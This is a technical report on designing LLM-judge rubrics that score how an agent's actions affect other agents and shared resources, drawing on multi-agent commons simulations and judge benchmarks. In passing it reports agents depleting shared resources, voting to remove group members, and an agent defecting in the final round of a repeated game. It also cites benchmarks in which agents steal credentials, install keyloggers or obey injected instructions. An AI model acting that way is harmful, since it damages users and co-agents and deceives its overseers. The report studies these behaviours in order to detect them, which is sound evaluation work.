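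The cutoff at 0 can cause a worse problem by giving every option the same score when restraint matters most. With β at 3, predicted welfare reaches zero when total demand reaches 30 units. If an agent expects the other four to demand 8 each, the total will be at least 32 whatever it chooses, so every candidate gets a group score of 0. The agent then takes as much as it can at any weight below 1. A judge with a fixed scale could fail in the same way if it gives every option the lowest mark once the situation is bad enough.

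### When all the agents make the same prediction

The group score also depends on a guess about what the others will do. In the experiment, each agent updated its estimate μ by mixing the old estimate with the average demand on the last step, in proportions set by a smoothing parameter α. Suppose five identical agents have weights above the threshold, can demand up to 8 units, and currently expect an average demand of 3. Each agent predicts that the other four will demand 12 units in total, which leaves room for 8 more, so all five demand 8 and the total reaches 40.

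What happens next depends on α. At 0.5, every agent raises its estimate to 5.5, predicts that the others alone will cause an overload, and demands nothing. The estimate then falls to 2.75 and all five demand 8 again, so the total keeps alternating between 40 and 0. At 0.3, the totals run 40, 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25 and so on toward 20. In both cases, each agent follows the rule correctly. The low overload rates at high weights indicate that the actual runs avoided the worst of these swings, perhaps because the models proposed varied candidates. The appendix also describes an optional safety margin, which makes agents aim for slightly less than the full capacity. This could keep small overshoots within capacity, but not the jump to 40.

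Language-model agents do fall into this pattern. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of the same model kept choosing the same ball when they had to pick different ones without communicating. Without any randomness in the models' output, no pair completed the task, even when one copy was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Asking each agent to predict the other's next move helped, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. When both agents had to choose the *same* ball, the predictions were more than 90% accurate, but agents could succeed at that task without predicting anything. Scoring an action's effects on others with a rubric depends on such predictions, and the relevant case for shared resources is the task with different balls, where the predictions were usually wrong.

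### How the wording of the question moves the threshold

The phrase "effect on the group" can refer to several quantities, and each needs a different weight even if the judge estimates it perfectly. The table compares four readings for the move from 4 to 8 units, with β at 1.6. The first row comes from Mumcu and Yilmaz, and the other three apply the same reasoning to their payoff formula.

| What the group score measures | Change when one of five agents moves from 4 to 8 | Threshold, 5 agents | Threshold, 50 agents |
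|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, actor included | −0.48 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Mean effect on the others | −1.28 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Total welfare, actor included | −2.40 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Sum of effects on the others | −5.12 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

For the mean effect on others, the threshold is 1 − β/n, or 0.68. For the sum, the agent compares a gain of 0.68 per unit with a loss of 1.28 to the others, so the threshold is 0.68/(0.68 + 1.28), or about 0.35. In a large group, the thresholds for the two averages are close to 1, while those for the two totals barely rise. The sum of effects on others is the externality. Another advantage of using it is that a weight of 0.5 makes the agent maximize total welfare, because its own gain and the others' losses count equally.

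A lower threshold doesn't in itself make a rubric better, but it is risky to reuse a weight from one rubric with another. Suppose a developer finds that 0.85 works with average welfare and then rewrites the question so that the judge adds up the effects on all other agents. In the earlier case where the others demand 3.5 units each, the agent gains 3.36 points by moving from 4 to 8, while the others lose only 2.56 in total. Under the new wording, an agent that can choose only 4 or 8 refuses this move at any weight above 0.57, so at 0.85 it would turn down a lot of useful work.

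The repository example has no β from which to calculate a threshold, so a developer would have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. They would have to repeat the search after changing the rubric, the scale or the judge.

### What scoring errors do to the choice

If a judge scores every candidate action 0.2 too high, the agent still makes the same choice. The choice can change if a candidate is too near the top of the scale for its score to rise by the full 0.2. A harsh or lenient judge is therefore less of a problem for choosing among actions than for deciding whether an action passes a fixed limit.

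Errors in the *differences* between candidates do matter. Judges may hesitate to use the ends of a scale and put a serious harm too close to a trivial one. If a judge shrinks all differences to a fraction k of their true size, a nominal weight of λ has the effect of

λ_eff = kλ / (1 − λ + kλ)

With k at one half, a weight of 0.85 acts like 0.74, which is too low to prevent overload in the five-agent game. The developer would have to raise the nominal weight to about 0.92 to get the intended effect. Exaggerated private scores have the same effect as a low k, because the rule responds only to the ratio between the two scores. These figures, like the ones below, are calculated from the selection rule and the payoffs, not measured in an experiment with judges.

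Rounding can hide small harms entirely. Suppose a judge reports the experiment's group score, with W_ref at 20, only in tenths. Going one unit over capacity lowers the true score from 1.00 to 0.97, which rounds back to 1.0, so the extra unit appears harmless. If all five agents rely on that score and go from 4 to 5 units, the overload is 5 units and each agent gets 3.4 points instead of 4.

The further λ is above the threshold, the more the judge can underestimate the harm without changing the agent's choice. At the threshold of exactly 0.85, any underestimate makes the agent choose 8 units over 4. At 0.9, the judge has to underestimate the harm by more than 37% before the choice changes. This is a reason to set λ somewhat higher than the theory requires, although doing so leads to more refusals if the judge tends to overestimate harm. If the judge's errors vary from one candidate to the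 next, picking the highest total also favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance.

Mumcu and Yilmaz warn that noisy or delayed estimates could weaken the stabilizing effect of λ. They suggest that an agent use a cautious lower bound for the group score when it is unsure.

### Whether asking about others changes behavior

Asking a model about other agents might also affect its behavior directly, without any formula, by changing which actions it considers. The best-known related experiment is in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the simulation GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everybody took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the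 stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within the first two months. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs across this and two similar scenarios.

The researchers then tried *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Agents that received the prompt survived four months longer on average, and each gained 29 more units of the resource. But the prompt gave the agents the sustainable limit, which the simulation had already calculated, and warned them that the stock would shrink if everybody exceeded it. A judge answering a rubric would have to work out that limit on its own, and the weaker models were bad at this. In separate tests by Piatti and colleagues, the models that calculated the limit more accurately also tended to survive longer.

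Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per setup. Some of their results were:

| Model | Months survived, no prompt | Months survived, with prompt | Gain per agent, no prompt | Gain per agent, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
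| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71.3 | 115.9 |

The GPT-4o result is the most informative. Those agents already preserved the lake without the prompt, but they took far less than they safely could. The prompt raised their catch close to the maximum of 120. An appeal to consider others is unlikely to make an agent take more, so the calculated limit probably caused much of the increase, at least for this model. An experiment could test this by giving one group of agents the limit, a second only the question, and a third neither. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison.

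Curvo and colleagues also found that the description of a situation can matter as much as the prompt. They replaced the lake with a shared house where agents had to remove accumulating trash, but kept the mathematics the same. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake within two months, kept the house livable for all 12 months without any prompt about universalization.

These are old models, but newer small ones still overuse shared resources when nobody asks them to hold back. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved a shared energy reserve as long as demand didn't exceed its maximum rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve below the level at which it renews fastest within five to seven rounds, although the researchers calculated that they could have sustained the reserve.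 The agents could not communicate, and the study didn't test a prompt about the group, so it shows only that these newer models still overuse shared resources.

Longer reasoning does not reliably replace such a prompt. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning made models less cooperative in public goods games, contrary to the researchers' expectations. It concludes that cooperation doesn't arise naturally as models become more capable.

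Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested a harsher version of GovSim in which five agents wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. When the lake could not feed all five, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5% with extended reasoning. In all 11 successful runs, the agents removed members from the group rather than fishing less.

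The structure of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Yuan and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in GovSim. Under the first, each agent had to predict what the others would do and respond to that. Under the second, it had to work out whether the resource was something to divide, use together or use in turn, and then take the part that went with its role. Total gain was 207 with the first set and 400 with the second. This supports asking what the shared situation requires before asking how others will act, although the study tested instructions for choosing an action, not a rubric for scoring one.

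Instructions can also change how a model judges the conduct of others. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to assign reputations to people who had helped or refused to help somebody. The effects of four additions to the prompt, including universalization and imagining oneself in the other person's position, varied by model. When the prompt told the models to maximize cooperation, all of them moved toward approving of help and disapproving of refusal, regardless of the reputation of the person asking. A group-impact rubric that emphasizes maximizing cooperation could therefore penalize an agent for refusing a harmful favor.

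Finally, Rehm tested how much short notes about consequences change votes. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, voted on a fixed law that removed one agent from the fishery. Most notes that only supplied information barely changed the votes, but notes saying that the removed agent would die or that removal required due process lowered support. A sentence about the voter's disposition, such as its duty to the community, could have a far larger effect, and one framing sentence could raise support for the voter's *own* removal from 2.5% to 91%.

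In a second test, the same removal passed 8% of the time when a preview identified the agent who would be removed, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Giving voters the full program didn't eliminate the difference, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. A rubric with a separate question about each of the other agents will tend to identify whoever loses. That may prevent needless harm, but when a lake can't feed every agent, it could also lead agents to reject the only law that would save the rest.

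## Writing the rubric: questions, scales and aggregation

Mumcu and Yilmaz's question, how an action affects each other agent's ability to succeed, contains several smaller questions that a judge has to settle before it can answer. A more explicit rubric would tell the judge to:

- list everyone the action affects, including teams and customers who have no agent in the conversation
- state what each of them is trying to do
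- say whether the action helps or hinders each one, and by how much, compared with a stated baseline action
- name the shared resource, and estimate how much of it the action uses and when that amount will be available again
- cite the line of the prompt or record that supports each answer
- answer "cannot tell" if no line does.

The list of affected parties comes first because each later score is for a party on the list. A party missing from it, like the absent teams in FavorBench, gets no score.

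### An illustrative rubric

The rubric below is an untested example written for this report. The judge gives one score to each affected party and one to each shared resource. The resource score covers only what happens after the current step, so that the same loss isn't counted twice.

| Score | An affected party, compared with the actor taking its usual share | A shared resource, after the current step |
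|---|---|---|
| +1 | Gains | More is available than before |
| 0 | Neither gains nor loses | Fully available again at the next step |
| −1 | Loses up to 10% of its payoff | Recovers while others still need it, but late |
| −2 | Loses between 10% and 50% | Recovers only after others have finished |
| −3 | Loses more than 50%, or cannot finish | Does not recover |
| Cannot tell | Nothing in the prompt or record settles it | Nothing in the prompt or record settles it |

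The five-agent congestion game shows how the levels work. As in the first worked example, the severity is 1.6 and the other four agents demand 4 units each, which is also the usual share. A judge that estimated every effect correctly would give these scores:

| Actor's demand | Actor's payoff | Loss to each other agent | Score for each other agent | True externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
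| 5 | 4.68 | 0.32 (8%) | −1 | −1.28 |
| 6 | 5.36 | 0.64 (16%) | −2 | −2.56 |
| 8 | 6.72 | 1.28 (32%) | −2 | −5.12 |

The resource scores 0 in every row because all 20 units are available again at the next step. In the earlier energy example, every party would score 0 this round, but the depleted reserve would get a negative score.

Demands of 6 and 8 receive the same scores although 8 does twice the harm. An agent choosing only between those two would take 8 at any social weight below 1. Splitting the −2 level at 25% would separate them, but it would add another boundary for the judge to get wrong. A developer could instead ask the judge for an estimated percentage and use a short script to sort the estimates into levels. The percentages would preserve differences within a level, although a judge without the payoff formula may have little basis for choosing 16% over 32%.

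### Criteria about what did not happen

Many criteria for group impact are negative ("does not delay other agents") or conditional ("waits if the resource is near its limit"). Both kinds are harder to check than a criterion that requires something to be present.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on checking single criteria. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with one output, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. Research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), account for 1,615 items, and records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens, account for 843. Two groups of people labeled every item independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.81 before settling their differences.

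The study scores judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a judge recognizes a satisfied criterion and how often it recognizes an unsatisfied one. Guessing scores 50%. Among 18 models tested in spring 2026, the best reached 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on coding records (GPT-5.4). The human labelers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as the labelers.

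These figures are probably optimistic for group impact. The coding criteria mostly concern whether an agent followed its instructions, which a judge can check in that agent's own record. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on missing outside information or combined several independent conditions. A criterion such as "Does not delay other agents" would often fail that filter, because the delay appears in the other agents' records.

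One of their examples shows how a negative criterion can mislead a judge. The criterion asked whether a coding assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, but a negative criterion requires checking the whole record for violations.

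The wording also determines whether missing evidence counts as harm. The human labelers had to mark a criterion as unsatisfied unless the record positively supported it. Suppose a judge follows that rule but is given only the retrying assistant's log. It would answer no both to "no other assistant was delayed", which counts as harm, and to "another assistant was delayed", which counts as harmless. An explicit "cannot tell" option would record that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to answer either way.

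A rubric with conditional criteria needs an answer for cases where the condition never arose. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. The prompt may have contributed to GPT-5.4's strictness, because it defined success as clearly following the requirement and failure as violating it or not following it when it applied. Neither definition covers a condition that never arose. A group-impact rubric can avoid this problem by first asking whether the resource was near its limit and, only if it was, asking whether the agent waited.

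### One overall score or several criteria

Separate criteria make a low score easier to explain, but they don't necessarily make it more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

- *Single rubric* puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score.
- *List of items* asks about each required element in a separate call and adds up the yes answers.
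- *Criteria decomposition* has a model split the rubric into subcriteria, which then receive weights.
- *Metaprompting* has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- *DSPy*, a prompt-optimization tool, searches for the wording that works best on synthetic examples.

They tested these methods on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and the records of agents ordering DNA through a supplier's API. Experts or other human graders had scored all of them. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are old models, and none are reasoning models.

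The table gives GPT-4.1's average error against the human scores as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 means the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average. In the "split" column, the first two rows use criteria decomposition and the others use a list of items.

| Material | Single rubric | Split into criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
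| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. The rows of the table are better evidence about the methods than the report's headline result, because each row holds the model constant. The headline result, that this method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly measures the benefit of a better model, since it compares the tested models with weaker judges (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, a model trained for grading) that also used the single rubric.

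Even there, the comparison is a somewhat unfair test of separate criteria. For the harmful requests, nine subcriteria replaced what was essentially the single question of whether the model complied. A model wrote those subcriteria, and an algorithm fitted their weights to synthetic examples, so we can infer little from the poor result about a few criteria that a person has written carefully. The biology answers came with ready-made lists of up to 22 elements, and scoring these separately reduced the error of all three smaller models, for example from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the DNA orders, however, separate criteria increased the error of all five models.

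Separate scores for group impact are useful even if they are no more accurate than an overall score, because an overall −2 doesn't show whether four agents each lost a little or one lost everything. But Dev and colleagues give developers good reason to keep the list of questions short and to compare it with a single overall question before relying on it.

### Judging criteria together or one at a time

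A judge can answer all the criteria in one call or use a separate call for each. With four other agents and one resource, the illustrative rubric needs five answers. On a coding record of average length, one call would process about 49,000 tokens, while five separate calls would process about 247,000.

Scoring several criteria in one call can make a judge much less accurate. On coding tasks, Peng and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy when a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. They attribute the difference to the evidence in coding records being scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs. Evidence is likely to be at least as scattered in records of several agents using a shared resource.

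To examine why the answers change, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared each model's verdict on a criterion judged alone with its verdict on the same criterion judged among others. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, all much smaller than the best judges in RuVerBench. On a set of medical conversations, the largest Qwen3 model's two sets of verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of cases. Randomness can't explain this, because each model's verdicts agreed at least 98% of the time across repeats of the same evaluation.

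Lengthening the list of criteria, reordering it, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations all changed the verdicts. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, the largest model's scores differed from its single-criterion scores by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. The errors went in both directions. In one example, a model judging three criteria together raised its score for comprehension from 3 to 4 and lowered its score for factual support from 3 to 2 for the same response. When scoring group impact, adding a question about one agent could therefore change another agent's score.

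The models were then trained to give the same verdicts when judging criteria together as when judging each one separately. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the share of scientific answers with identical verdicts under both methods rose from 22% to 59%. But greater consistency didn't always mean better verdicts. On the medical conversations, that model's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time before the training and 73.1% after it. Judging related criteria together can also sometimes provide useful context, according to the paper.

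Scoring each agent in a separate call can produce inconsistent scores, because the criteria for different agents depend on the same facts. If the judge assumes a total demand of 22 units in one call and 24 in another, it may give different scores to two agents in the same position. A developer could have the judge establish the shared facts once, such as the capacity, the current load and the list of agents, and then include them in each agent's call. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement for group impact.

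In RuVerBench, asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer improved accuracy, with most of the gain reached by three to five votes. Voting only reduces random variation, so it won't correct a judge that consistently misses the same harm.

Changing the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the models were told to accept a criterion only if the record satisfied it explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records rose by 11.8 points, but Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. The paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, yet Kimi was the strongest of the six models in this test. The test also used only a fifth of the benchmark. If that fifth kept the original proportions, it contained about 29 unsatisfied coding criteria in four categories, and changing the verdict on any one of them would move the overall score by nearly two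 points. Small changes in accuracy may therefore be due to chance, though the large ones are probably real.

### Yes-or-no items and graded scales

Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people can reproduce them, whereas a graded scale needs more design and more subjective calibration. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* also found yes-or-no verdicts more stable. When a criterion was judged both alone and among others, the two verdicts matched 73% to 89% of the time on yes-or-no items, 71% to 77% on a scale from 0 to 4, and 61% to 72% on a scale from 1 to 5. The dataset with the 1-to-5 scale had only three criteria per response, while the yes-or-no dataset averaged more than eleven. However, the three datasets covered different subjects, and a scale with more levels offers more ways to disagree by a single step.

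A plain yes-or-no item doesn't suit an externality, which is a matter of degree. "Does this action harm another agent?" gets the same answer for a delay of ten seconds and for a deleted file. A series of yes-or-no questions about the same agent can recover the degrees:

1. Does the agent lose anything?
2. Does it lose more than 10% of its payoff?
3. Does it lose more than 50%, or become unable to finish?

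Each yes lowers the score by one, which gives the levels 0 to −3 of the illustrative rubric. Separate answers also make it possible to catch some mistakes that a single number would hide, since yes to the third question and no to the second is a contradiction. With four other agents, this method takes twelve questions instead of four, so it makes most sense for decisions where a wrong score would have serious consequences.

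### A judge design for mixed-motive games

Among tested systems, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) may have the design closest to a group-impact judge. Its 24 *mixed-motive games*, which include a public goods game and a common pool resource game, give players reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Eleven models and 50 people played the games, and each episode received three separate assessments.

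Fixed rules calculate measures of the agent's behavior, such as its payoff and how often it cooperated. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores the reasons the agent gave at each step on several dimensions, including its motives, its beliefs about the other players, and how far ahead it was thinking. A judge also assigns each message one of 15 labels, such as a promise, a threat, a concession or withheld information, and can add a confidence score. A later step compares the promises with the actions that followed.

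This division of labor would suit a group-impact rubric too. A program calculates whatever the rules determine, and the judge handles only language. Keeping the three assessments separate also shows when they conflict, such as when an agent keeps cooperating while its stated reasons become more selfish.

Xie and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge and the consensus of three experts who annotated 200 episodes. Most disagreements concerned borderline message categories, not labels related to deception. Two people who tested the 15 labels on a separate sample agreed with each other (kappa = 0.82), so the labels are clear enough for people to use. Neither check covers externalities, because the judge scores motives and messages, not what happened to the other players. An agent can describe generous motives in a polite message and still use up the shared stock.

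### Who writes the criteria

A rubric can only detect harms that its author thought of. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to widen the range of criteria by having one model write them in five roles: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model wrote about three to seven yes-or-no criteria for a given question and rated the importance of each from 1 to 3. The method then pooled the criteria and removed exact duplicates.

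In one example, a user asked for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ. A rubric from a single generic evaluator rewarded listing them all, while the pooled rubric rewarded admitting that a full list was impractical and narrowing the scope.

The researchers tested the rubrics by checking whether they gave the best of several responses the highest score. With a small Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench-2 was 40.3% with one generic evaluator, 43.9% when that evaluator wrote criteria five times, and 51.2% with the five roles. On JudgeBench, which pairs one correct response with one incorrect one, accuracy was 40.9%, 45.1% and 55.1%. Most of the gain came from the different roles rather than the larger number of criteria. A coin flip would get 50% on JudgeBench, so the scores below that suggest many ties, which are common when a score is based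 on a few yes-or-no items. Part of the gain may come from breaking those ties.

For group impact, the natural roles are the affected parties: each of the other agents, the provider of the resource, and a customer. Fu and colleagues did not test this extension of their method. They used the same five roles for every question and acknowledge that some questions need different ones. All the roles are the same model with different prompts, so a kind of harm outside the model's knowledge will be missing from every role's list.

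The method would also need to handle near-duplicate criteria differently. If three roles write slightly different versions of "does not delay others", it keeps all three, on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. That is reasonable when scoring the quality of an answer, but in a group-impact score it would count the same ten-minute delay three times.

### Combining the answers

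Fu and colleagues combine the answers with a weighted mean, a common choice:

S = Σ_k w_k · s_k / Σ_k w_k

Here s_k is 1 if the action satisfies criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. This formula can give a high score to an action that severely harms one agent. Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria. One of them, "leaves every other agent able to finish", has a weight of 3, and the other 24 have a weight of 2, for a total of 51. An action that ruins one agent's task but satisfies everything else scores 48/51, or 0.94. An action that harms nobody but fails two minor criteria about tone scores 47/51, or 0.92, so an agent maximizing the score would choose the first action.

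Scoring each party separately doesn't solve this if you then average the scores. Under the illustrative rubric, one agent that cannot finish gets −3. The mean is −0.75 if three other agents are unaffected, but only −0.06 if 48 others are.

Adding up the scores avoids this dilution but can still rank actions wrongly, because the levels aren't proportional to the harm. Suppose one action reduces the payoff of each of four agents by 5%, and another leaves one agent unable to finish and the rest unharmed. The scores add up to −4 and −3, so the second action looks better. A developer can correct this by converting each level into a typical loss before adding, such as 5% for −1, 30% for −2 and 75% for −3. The totals are then 20% and 75% of one agent's payoff, and the first action is better. In the congestion game, the same conversion estimates the harm of demanding 8 units at 120% of one agent's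 payoff, close to the true 128%. It also gives 120% for a demand of 6, where the true figure is 64%, because the judge placed both demands on the same level and no conversion can separate them.

The lowest individual score should stay visible next to the total. A developer could also forbid any action that gives someone a −3, but if every option does, the agent still needs the totals to choose among them.

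The aggregation also needs a rule for "cannot tell" answers. Leaving them out or counting them as 0 treats unknown effects as harmless, so an agent choosing between an action with a small known harm and one whose effect nobody can assess would choose the second. Counting "cannot tell" as −1 or −2 follows Mumcu and Yilmaz's advice to use a cautious estimate, but it makes agents avoid unfamiliar actions that are harmless. For actions with large possible effects, asking a person or collecting more information is better than either approach.

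Averaging over time causes the same problem as averaging over agents. In an example from M3-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, cooperating for nine and defecting in the last. Its behavior scored 95 out of 100 in rounds 1 to 3, 93 in rounds 4 to 9, and 12 in round 10. The average is 85.5, which would suggest a dependable partner. Self-interest in its stated reasons had already risen from 34 to 63 in the middle rounds, and it reached 94 in the last. A judge that reports the trend and the worst round would provide a warning that is lost in the average.

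When several agents produce a result together, an evaluator may also want to divide the rubric's score among them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) does this with a version of the Shapley value that needs only one record. For each satisfied criterion, a language model traces which earlier messages the relevant part of the output depended on, and the agents that were jointly necessary share the criterion's weight equally. For instance, if one agent found the key evidence and another wrote the passage that satisfies the criterion, each gets half. A third agent that only reworded the evidence gets nothing if the passage didn't need the rewording.

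In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination of agents, and it ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is identical). The result depends heavily on the judge's verdicts, because an unsatisfied criterion adds nothing to the agents' shares. If the judge wrongly marks a satisfied criterion as unsatisfied, the shares lose that criterion's whole weight.

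The method also traces content that reaches the final output, but many externalities leave no content there. Jiang and colleagues found cases where an agent contributed little to the output but did a lot of damage when it failed. In the API example, the retrying assistant delays the other four assistants' answers by two minutes, but none of its requests appear in those answers. Tracing their content would therefore assign the retrying assistant no share of the delay.

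## What the judge needs to see

Before an action, a judge has to predict its effects, and afterwards it has to find them in somebody's records. The two tasks need different information, and each gap leads to its own error:

| When | What the judge needs | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The other agents' goals and deadlines | Treats a delay the same whether or not it makes someone fail |
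| Before | What the others plan to do next | Misjudges how much of the resource they will need |
| Before | How much is left, and what happens when it runs short | Misses the point where a little extra use becomes costly |
| Afterwards | The other agents' records | Counts their losses as zero |
| Afterwards | The resource's state before and after the action | Can't tell new damage from an old condition |
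| Afterwards | Who else was using the resource | Blames the actor for someone else's load, or the reverse |
| Afterwards | A reading taken late enough | Misses harm that hasn't appeared yet |

One missing rule can change the judge's prediction. In the API example, a judge that didn't know about the provider's throttling would expect the other four assistants to finish at minute ten as usual, so it would see no harm in the retries.

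The other agents' goals matter just as much. A two-minute delay may do the other four assistants no harm if they have until minute 15, but all four fail if they have only until minute 11. Their plans are harder to obtain, and the agents in Mumcu and Yilmaz's experiment projected past demand forward instead. The experiments closest to this problem test judges on records of finished tasks or on plans for an agent's own task, so we don't yet know how well a judge can predict effects on other agents.

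### Where the harm shows up

A judge that scores an action afterward can observe its effects instead of predicting them, but only if it looks where they appear. The actor's trajectory records what the actor did and saw, and the actor had no reason to check on anyone else. The harm may appear only in another agent's log, in the state of the shared resource, or weeks later, when someone runs code that depends on two contradictory edits.

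*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives a made-up example in which an agent emails a slide deck to the group that the user named. The log looks like a routine internal email, but the group's member list, which only the mail system shows, includes an outside address.

A judge could catch this by looking up the member list. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that use a fixed set of materials from those that carry out checks before deciding. The second kind can open a file, query a database or rerun code, and use the results to choose the next check. This helps when the log omits something about the environment or when the judge lacks a fact it could look up, such as a provider's throttling rule.

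### A judge that reads the world

Setia and colleagues tested whether a judge finds more harm when it can inspect what the agent left behind. They kept the judge model and the definition of harm the same and changed only the evidence. One judge read the trajectory, including the agent's final message. Another never saw the trajectory but had read-only tools for inspecting what the agent left behind. A third had both.

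Two of the three environments came from the benchmark DecodingTrust-Arena. In one, agents with command-line access copied private files, installed keyloggers or damaged data. In the other, agents using a web browser stole passwords and payment cards or tampered with a user's saved data. The third, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recordings of an agent operating a computer, covering deliberate misuse, instructions hidden in data, and the agent's own mistakes. No live machine was available for OS-Harm, so the state judge inspected recorded screens and the original files.

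The table shows how many confirmed harms each judge caught, with versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge:

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | At least one of the two | One judge with both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |

Across the two DecodingTrust environments, the trajectory judge caught 53% of the harms, the state judge caught 91%, and at least one of the two caught 94%. Nearly all of the gain over the trajectory judge alone therefore came from reading the state. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge caught 67%, and at least one of the two caught 77%.

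These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers confirmed the harms. In the DecodingTrust environments, an independent check inspected the live system, so every confirmed harm had left some trace in the state. For OS-Harm, people labeled the recordings by reading the trajectories, which favors the trajectory judge. Each judge did best where the harms had been confirmed with the kind of evidence it sees. In OS-Harm, if the agent did damage that the labelers couldn't see, a correct alarm would be counted as false. The totals also leave out any harm that the original check or the labelers missed, so the judges' recall over all harms may be lower.

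The harms were also mostly theft and damage to a user's data. Nobody measured losses to other agents that share a resource, so I would not expect the 94% figure to carry over to externalities. What each judge missed is more useful than that figure.

The trajectory judge missed a case in which the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, because the log showed only that the agent had written a card. The browser's stored data showed the substitution. The state judge, by contrast, couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A judge of shared resources would have the same problem without a snapshot from before the action. The state judge also inspected one machine before a keylogger's effect had appeared.

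Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were OS-Harm cases in which the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. It isn't obvious that these should count toward a group-impact score. An agent that tries to take the only key and fails hasn't delayed anybody, so the attempt shouldn't count toward a score for effects, though it might count toward a score for conduct.

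### Why one judge with both sources did no better

A single judge given all the evidence caught fewer harms than the two separate judges did between them. The gap was one harm in each DecodingTrust environment and five on OS-Harm, which is weak evidence on its own. According to the paper's abstract, the combined judge also missed more harms than the state judge, but the paper's tables show this only in the browser, where the combined judge missed two harms and the state judge missed one.

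The difference in effort is much clearer. On the OS-Harm recordings, the state judge made an average of 18.5 calls to gather evidence, while the combined judge, which also had the trajectory, averaged 7.4 with the same model and budget. In one browser case, the state judge found the harm, but the same model reported none when given the trajectory.

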